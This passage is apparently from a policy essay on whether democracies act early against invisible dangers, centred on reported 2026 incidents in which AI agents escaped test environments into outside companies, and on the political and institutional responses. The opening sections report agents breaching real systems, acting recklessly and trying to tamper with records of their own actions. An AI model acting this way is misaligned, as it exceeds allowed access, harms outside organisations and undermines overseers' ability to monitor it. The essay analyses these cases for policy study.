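In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026) describe similar incidents at Meta and Google. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training a second time.

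These events meet only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested that greater harm was possible, but the companies generally knew about them before the public did and could explain what had gone wrong when they announced them. The victims were also mostly organisations that few voters had dealt with. An oil spill ruins the livelihoods of fishermen, who can vote and lobby, while a break-in at Hugging Face creates no comparable group.

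Anthropic's own account could support either reading of a near miss. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That sounds like a mistake better engineering can prevent. Anthropic also concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is more worrying, because correcting the configuration would not change how the models behave.

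The incidents support Goertzel's view, at least for present systems, because these systems misbehaved while people could still stop them. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the OpenAI agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The agents failed, but a more capable system might succeed, so the incident can also be seen as an early, clumsy version of what Bostrom feared.

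Both views could turn out to be right at different times. If developers train their next models to stop behaving in these ways, there may be fewer incidents, either because the models are safer or because they are better at avoiding detection. A small number of incidents in 2027 would therefore be much harder to interpret than the large number in the summer of 2026.

### The reaction in Congress

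On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. That week, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Proposals ranged from a special committee to a compulsory "kill switch" for turning off AI systems.

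Coxon's post seems to have alarmed Congress more than weeks of news about hacking had, although it contained no new evidence about how an AI might kill everybody, and researchers' estimates of extinction risk are unreliable. An insider who gives up his shares in a company to warn about it is easier to believe than a stranger who makes a forecast. The incidents probably helped too, and BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) mentions them as background to the researchers' warnings. The timing alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

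The alarm did not produce a law. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres but no broader regulation. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on a joint bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the wider talks had stalled.

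Trump's opposition was a large obstacle to regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he remained opposed. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that he called talk of AI risks a hoax and argued that slowing American companies would help China.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would pause advanced AI development and ban both AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the precursor ban would cover existing models. Congress has not passed the bill.

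By early December the proposals had become more detailed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They also report that a White House task force on AI had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration was therefore demanding more from companies than Trump's comments in September had suggested, though Congress had still passed no law requiring the audits.

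### Europe, California and the United Nations

The European Commission could act under an existing law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January.

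Even so, the law exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, Europe will have written a law about dangerous AI before the danger was visible, but the law will not cover the tests in which the danger first appeared.

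California's response fits Kingdon's theory well, because a proposal that had failed when the danger was theoretical was ready for use once there were incidents to cite. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for compulsory standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments.

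Legislators introduced several bills soon after these recommendations, on 7 December. They included AB 1, which would strengthen the 2025 law, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies use for AI research. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports both and thinks SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier.

International action has been weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cannot force countries to agree on a global framework with independent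 oversight, but on 23 November he asked them to do so within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

This table sets out the main responses. Its middle column is a judgement based on their timing and the reasons people gave for them.

| Response | Main prompt | Does it bind anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | Argument, after ChatGPT's release | It did until January 2025 |
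| EU AI Act, 2024 | Argument | Yes, though it exempts research |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly argument | Yes, mainly on disclosure and safety plans |
| US order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Probably worries about safeguards | Yes, for one company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Insiders' warnings, after incidents | No |
| Planned EU investigations | Incidents | Not yet, but they could lead to fines |
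| California's recommendations, November 2026 | Incidents | No |
| Paris Call and UN appeal, November 2026 | Probably incidents and warnings | No |

Most of the binding laws were passed before the incidents, in response to arguments, and the responses to the incidents are not yet binding. But December 2026 is too early for a fair comparison, because legislatures have had only a few months to respond to the events of that summer. After the Exxon Valdez accident, Congress took 17 months to pass a law, even with bills already drafted.

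### What the public thinks

For AI, Bostrom was probably wrong to assume that the public would be hard to persuade before it had seen the danger. In May 2023, shortly before the extinction statement and three years before the break-ins, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

In September 2026 about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls asked different questions, so the differences between them don't show that the incidents changed people's minds. Quinnipiac had also asked in March, before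 the incidents, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was little different in September, at 53 per cent.

The Quinnipiac poll also found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Asked about the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

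However, most respondents would not feel any loss from slowing AI, and a poll does not show whether they would vote against a politician who refused to slow it. The evidence on floods and storms suggests that people can want prevention without rewarding politicians for it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders believes AI became a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

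People also differ in why they worry about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. A politician could satisfy most of the first group by passing laws on fraud or weapons, but those laws would do little about a treacherous turn.

### Early action or talk without constraint

One can argue that democracies are responding early to AI. No AI catastrophe has happened, yet the EU and three American states have passed laws, the US government has taken two models offline and Congress has detailed bills to consider. Governments did much less about CFCs in the first three years after Rowland and Molina's theory. Several of the AI laws came from argument alone, contrary to what Bostrom's generalisation would suggest. Where a government already had powers, as in Europe, it could start using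 them within three months of the first disclosure.

The counterargument is that none of this has stopped any company from building more powerful AI for long. The state laws mostly require companies to explain their plans and report what goes wrong. The largest European fine for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, which the company might willingly pay to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work but resumed it after adding safeguards. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

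Both descriptions are accurate, and they fit the pattern in the historical cases. Without a catastrophe to prompt them, democracies have adopted only precautions against AI that impose little burden. An AI company loses little by publishing a safety plan but could lose its market position by stopping development.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the present measures will lead to stricter ones. Disclosure rules can give a regulator the evidence it needs to ask for more power. They can also satisfy voters that the government has done something, and so end the opportunity to pass stricter rules after an incident.

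Competition, as well as invisibility, delays action. Trump's argument about China would apply just as well if every voter had watched an AI break into a hospital. Scribner describes the same problem between companies, each of which risks falling behind if it slows down alone. Another incident might frighten rivals into an agreement, or persuade each that it must win the race. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, has seen the same incidents as Miotti and drawn a different conclusion. He accepts that models can go beyond what people ask them to do, but he told Ahmed that it takes "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to make this an existential question.

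By the earlier calculation, waiting is a good strategy only if a warning is likely and governments are likely to act on it. The incidents are a reason to expect some warning about AI, but the response so far gives less reason to expect governments to act.

### How long a warning lasts

An early incident is useful only if governments have time to react. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that there may be much less time than usual. AI already does much of the work of building new AI. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. If AI could do all the research, each improvement would speed up the next.

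One analysis of past progress suggests that the pace of AI development could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of the full automation of AI research, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The estimate is uncertain, because a shortage of computing power for experiments or of useful data might slow progress. But suppose that AI was already advancing at that pace when a serious incident occurred, and that the incident led to a law within 17 months, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. In that time, AI would advance as much as it would in about 14 years at today's rate, and the law would deal with systems that were no longer in use.

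Chan and colleagues argue that governments must make plans in advance and carry them out as evidence emerges. Mengesha reaches a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear safety and disease control, where organisations learned to work together over decades of practice. With AI, organisations would have to learn to work together before the kind of event that usually prompts them to start.

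## Whether institutions can be reformed to act sooner

Chan and colleagues want governments to plan for AI before an incident forces them to, which is sensible for any danger that may give no warning. But governments are unlikely to do this if nobody in them represents future generations, knows about the danger or gains anything by preventing it. Reformers have proposed remedies for each of these problems.

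Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for charitable donors, sorts the causes of political short-termism in a similar way. Officials may lack knowledge, care too little about the future, or work in institutions that stop them from acting on what they know and want. A reform aimed at one cause does little about the others. For example, better forecasts won't persuade a minister who would lose her seat by acting on them.

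*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) surveys what countries have tried so far. It is a report for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, and it concentrates on climate change. Climate change is slow and by now fairly visible, so the report's evidence is less useful for engineered viruses or other dangers that nobody has seen.

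### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Jonas complained that people who don't exist yet have no lobby. A few parliaments have tried to supply one by appointing a commissioner or ombudsman for future generations. Most of these officials can only give advice, but three had stronger powers:

| Post | Main powers | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, 2001 | Demand information and delay bills, on any subject except foreign policy | Parliament abolished it after one term |
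| Hungary, 2007 | Delay decisions and go to court | Parliament reduced it in 2011 to a deputy of the general human rights ombudsman |
| Wales, 2015 | Review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer in public | It still exists, but cannot stop a decision |

Three cases are too few to show that politicians get rid of powerful commissioners and tolerate weak ones. Averchenkova and colleagues report that politicians found the Israeli and Hungarian posts too intrusive, but also that critics in Israel objected to the cost. Hungary was also replacing its whole constitution in 2011 and merged several ombudsmen into one office. Weak institutions can close too. Averchenkova and colleagues list twelve parliamentary committees for the future, none of which has binding powers, and three have closed.

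The Welsh commissioner has the best-known success. In 2019 the first minister of Wales, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the Well-being of Future Generations Act, the law that created her post, and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. Drakeford confirmed that the Act was instrumental in his decision. He also had to consider the cost, so the commissioner may only have strengthened a case he already found persuasive.

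Seven years later, in October 2026, a new government announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road*, 2026). The options could include a new motorway, although the government has ruled out the original route (Ames, *In search of the least best solution*, 2026). Drakeford's own party now wants a relief road (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing*, 2026). The present commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026), but he cannot stop them.

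The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Act in March 2026. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), its report, found that results were mixed, few members of the public knew about the law, and sceptics complained of its "lack of teeth". Public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). The first commissioner used her power to review public bodies only twice. The office still carries out reviews, including Future Generations Cymru's *Section 20 Review* (2026), but an accounting problem prevents it from saving money to pay for them. The committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, one of the powers that Hungary took away.

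Even a commissioner with a veto would be of limited use against existential risks. The commissioner could delay a harmful decision, such as licensing a dangerous experiment, but couldn't make a government inspect laboratories or search for asteroids. A proposal by the political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli has the same weakness. It would let a minority of legislators, perhaps a third, delay a bill that they think would harm future people. No parliament has tried this, and a minority could also use it to block bills that it dislikes for other reasons.

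Courts can sometimes order a government to act. More than half of the world's constitutions now mention future generations, compared with fewer than ten before the late 1960s. Most of these provisions concern the environment, natural resources or public debt. Kenya's constitution goes unusually far by letting anyone sue over a likely violation of the right to a healthy environment without showing that somebody has already suffered harm. This removes one legal reason for waiting until the damage is visible. But a judge still needs evidence that the harm is likely, which is hardest to produce for an unprecedented danger.

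So far, these representatives have mainly helped with slow problems. The Welsh commissioner could in principle take up the threat of engineered viruses, but the Welsh government has no control over defence or national security. The post also would not help its holder discover a danger that experts had missed.

### Finding out about dangers earlier

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on long-term issues such as population change, and the committee responds. It does not deal with ordinary bills. Averchenkova and colleagues think such committees work best when they are removed from daily politics in this way, because members of different parties find it easier to agree.

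The committee is part of a wider Finnish system of strategic foresight, which means working out several possible futures, and the early signs of each, instead of predicting one. This suits invisible dangers better than a representative does, because a scenario can include something that has never happened. A committee can study a threat for years without changing the budget, but foresight has had some effect on policy. Averchenkova and colleagues credit the Finnish system with helping to deliver the country's 2035 plans for cutting carbon emissions, and a similar committee in Chile with supporting the creation of a science ministry in 2018. These results are modest, and neither concerned a danger that nobody had seen.

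National risk registers, which rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, influence important decisions more directly. Britain's register ranked influenza at the top, yet the country was still badly prepared for Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues would therefore start with what a government must be able to do, instead of how likely each disaster is. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an AI system copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. They don't need to agree on how likely this is.

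In a trial of the method, the research team drew up 28 AI scenarios and 65 things a government might need to do, but had time to rate only 13 of the 65. All but one of the 13 required advance preparation. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most of the rules the team tried for setting priorities. A government could therefore start by deciding which agency would lead in each kind of crisis, which costs very little. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two for each item, so the ranking could easily change. The method also depends on who chooses the scenarios. In the mid-2000s the United States based its planning on 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were still recent, and scenario planning can end up focusing on the kind of disaster that happened last.

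In December 2022 the US Congress required a broader assessment by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a large defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. RAND published the first assessment in 2024, covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising.

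This law shows that a democracy can choose to examine invisible dangers, and Congress passed it without a public campaign. But it does not oblige the government to reduce any of the risks that the assessment finds, and ten years between assessments is far too long for a technology like AI. An assessment can still be useful later, just as the astronomers' plan for finding asteroids was ready when a comet hit Jupiter.

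### Changing what decision-makers stand to gain

A politician who knows about a danger may still ignore it if prevention wins no votes. One proposed remedy is to lengthen parliamentary terms to 9, 10 or even 15 years. Averchenkova and colleagues find no evidence that this would automatically make laws more far-sighted, and voters would have to wait longer to remove a bad government.

A rough calculation suggests that longer terms would give politicians little more reason to work on preventing rare catastrophes. In the simplified version of Fox and Van Weelden's model, a politician gains from working on prevention only if the chance of a crisis during her term is above one in three. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, her term would have to last about 40 years to reach that threshold. Lowering the voting age to 16 would add voters with more years ahead of them, but politicians would still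 have to win the next election.

Citizens chosen by lot do not face re-election. Lottocracy would put them in charge, but a citizens' assembly can also work alongside an elected parliament, which is by far the more common arrangement. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a count of about 230 assemblies on climate change since the 1970s. Smith (2021), in *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?*, argues that most other reforms give responsibility for the future to members of the existing political class, whom much of the public already distrusts. He thinks a wide range of citizens would judge the interests of future people better and make hard decisions easier to accept.

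He draws on the political theorist Michael MacKenzie for three reasons why discussion might make people look further ahead:

- They think slowly and carefully instead of reacting.
- They have to justify their views to one another, and a plainly selfish preference for the present is hard to defend in public.
- They can make commitments to one another and work out how to keep them.

Some experiments support the general idea. In one that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues reported in 2017, small groups in Japan chose between earning more themselves and leaving more for the next group. When someone was assigned to speak for future groups, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, Keishiro Hara and colleagues asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, while others planned as themselves. The two sides then negotiated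 a set of measures, more than half of which came from the 2060 side.

Both effects are large, but the organisers had told some participants to take the side of future people. The experiments therefore show that giving someone this role can change a group's choice, but they do not show that discussion alone can. Hauser and colleagues' players saved a resource for strangers by voting, without any discussion. The participants in the discussion experiments also knew what would harm the next generation, whereas an assembly on existential risk would first have to decide which dangers were real.

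Citizens' assemblies have had mixed success. Ireland's, with 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge as chair, discussed climate change in 2017. About 80 per cent of the members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. Parliament set up a special committee to consider the recommendations, and this led to a national climate plan in 2019 and a stronger climate law in 2021. France's assembly of 150 members made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron rejected three immediately, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

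In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose permanent "futures assemblies" of randomly chosen citizens with a mandate to represent future generations. They also propose a separate house of parliament for the same purpose. No country has created one. Belgium has taken a smaller step. Rules adopted in 2023 and 2024 allow its federal parliament to set up committees of politicians and randomly chosen citizens, whose recommendations parliament must consider.

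A citizens' assembly could help with both slow and invisible dangers, since its members have time to listen to experts. But there is little evidence that assemblies help with invisible ones. The nearest precedent may be the residents' board that reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, and it decided that the research could continue. Also, a government that follows an assembly's advice and imposes heavy burdens still has to face millions of voters who haven't studied the danger as the assembly's few members have.

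### Agreeing in advance when to act

Even a well-informed government with good intentions can take too long to decide. It can save time by deciding in advance what it will do if a particular sign of danger appears. Some AI developers have made such promises, called if-then commitments. For example, if a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests for such abilities to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive. They want states to make similar plans, with the authority, money and expertise in place before anybody needs them.

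An agreement made in advance can help a lot if a warning comes. In the earlier example of waiting to learn, a government with a 60 per cent chance of acting on a warning did slightly better by acting at once, at an expected cost of 5, than by waiting, at about 5.2. If an agreement raised that chance to 90 per cent, the expected cost of waiting would fall to about 2.8. The agreement would make no difference if no warning came.

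Rules like this have their best record in public finance. Switzerland's "debt brake", which 85 per cent of voters approved, has applied since 2003. It sets a yearly limit on federal spending that rises when the economy is weak and falls when it is strong. Parliament can exceed the limit in a crisis, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, but only with a special majority and a schedule for repayment. Switzerland's public debt is now among the lowest in Europe relative to the size of its economy.

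Debt, though, is easy to measure, and everyone agrees on how to count it. AI developers publish thresholds that differ substantially, and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens developers' promises. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures it can verify. Governments unsure where the danger begins could also have trouble keeping their promises, as the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games did.

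For slow dangers, governments can agree on when they will reconsider their policies. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review the science at least every four years, and they can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they used these provisions to replace the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The phase-out probably did as much for the ozone layer as the first agreement, and governments did not have to know in 1987 how bad the damage would be.

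Fast-moving dangers may call for emergency powers, which governments can abuse. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested in 2004 that such powers should lapse after a couple of months unless the legislature renews them by a growing majority, of 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. A government could act at once but would soon need the opposition's support. This suits an outbreak that ends within a year or two much better than it suits a dangerous technology. The technology may remain a threat for decades, and just over a fifth of legislators could eventually block renewal of the powers.

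Limiting emergency powers also does not make a government use them early. The British parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of the powers, but the virus was already spreading quickly through the country. A government that declared an emergency before anyone was ill would have to persuade people with a forecast, which is the difficulty Bostrom described.

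### Whether protection has to be permanent

Any of these reforms might fail if the next government can repeal it. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that this creates a conflict with democracy itself. They are replying to Barrett and Schmidt, who think that democracies can give great weight to the distant future and remain democratic. Gregory and Maheshwari say that institutions designed for this purpose would need five features:

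- Voters could not abolish them.
- Later majorities could not easily overturn their decisions. A change to AI safety rules might need 90 per cent support, for example.
- Their authority would come from expertise and not from elections.
- Elections, budget cuts and protests could not put pressure on them.
- The interests of future people would prevail over those of living people when the two conflicted.

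Gregory and Maheshwari then imagine a democracy that adopts these features one at a time. Officials no longer have to seek a new mandate, later majorities can't change course, and experts answer to people who do not exist yet. The country might still hold elections, but voters would have little left to decide. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that this might be justified to protect humanity, and they don't object to ordinary long-term planning. But they argue that supporters of the more ambitious project are replacing democracy while claiming to preserve it.

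The argument is persuasive against an institution designed to steer civilisation for millions of years, but much weaker against efforts to prevent extinction in the next few decades. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who cared only about the distant future would want the five features, but that a policy can do a great deal of good without them. For example, a law that a simple majority can repeal still protects people while it is in force. Preventing extinction also doesn't usually require future people's interests to override everyone else's, since people alive today would die too.

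Democracies can also make an institution durable, but not permanent, by requiring two parliaments in a row to vote for its abolition. Suppose each new parliament has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to abolish a commissioner. If one vote is enough, the post has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten parliaments. If two consecutive votes are needed, its chance of survival rises to about 73 per cent, and voters can still remove it within two elections. Sweden changes its constitution in roughly this way, with a general election between the two votes. The real advantage would be smaller because a parliament often agrees with the one before it, but a democracy ought to be able to abolish a post that voters consistently oppose for years.

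Later generations will probably know more, which is also a good reason to let them revise precautions. If American officials had needed a 90 per cent majority to relax their rules on recombinant DNA, patients might have waited much longer for new medicines. The same requirement would make it just as hard to strengthen a rule that was too weak.

Even a constitutional rule can change quickly when people see a danger. Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing, and amending it takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. In March 2025 both houses agreed within weeks to exempt most additional defence spending, mainly because of the threat from Russia. Requiring a special majority protects a policy against brief shifts in public opinion, but it might not protect spending on an invisible danger when lawmakers want the money for a visible one.

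Gregory and Maheshwari's objection remains serious for precautions that must never lapse. If a single laboratory could create a mirror organism that nobody could contain, a 30-year ban might only postpone the disaster. Bostrom's surveillance system might also only postpone disaster if it ended and somebody could always build the weapon it was meant to prevent. Supporters of such measures cannot promise both complete protection and a complete right to change course. They can hope that 30 years is long enough to develop a defence, but a constitution cannot guarantee it.

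### Whether voters would agree to reform

A more practical objection is that reform needs support from the same voters who have not seen the danger. Voters who will not pay to prevent an engineered pandemic seem unlikely to support a powerful institution that would make them pay. If they would support one, they could perhaps support the precautions directly.

One reply is that people may accept a general rule more easily than a particular sacrifice. A voter who dislikes every cut in public spending can still vote for a limit on debt. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States that found more than 75 per cent support for institutions for future generations. But the Swiss had watched their debts grow during the 1990s before they voted for a debt limit, so the problem was visible to them. The survey respondents gave up nothing by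 agreeing, and may not have had an office with real power in mind.

Support among specialists can also be mistaken for public support. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents in a survey of the Welsh commissioner's stakeholders had a positive impression of the office. Those respondents already had some connection to its work, and the Senedd's committee found that most of the public knew little about the Act. An institution that few voters have heard of is easy to create, but few people will defend it when a government wants to abolish it or build a road over its objections.

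Advocates interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues recommend building support gradually across several parties, and talking about people's own children and grandchildren instead of an abstract future. They also warn against presenting the cause as only a matter of climate policy. This approach seems to have worked fairly well in Wales, where a national conversation about people's hopes for the country came before the law. But it may be too slow for some dangers. One interviewee said the commissioner's work took at least eight years to have a measurable effect.

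Conditional powers could make agreement easier. A parliament might pass a law that restricts a dangerous kind of research only if independent inspectors find an agreed sign of danger. Citizens who think the danger is imaginary would have less reason to oppose the law, because they would expect the restrictions never to apply, and those who take the danger seriously would have protection ready. If the restrictions would cost a company £100 million and its managers see a 1 per cent chance that inspectors will find the sign, the law's expected cost to the company is £1 million. The company might still oppose it, and the two sides would have to agree on the sign and trust the inspectors. For a danger that gives no sign at all, the parliament would have to impose the restrictions from the start.
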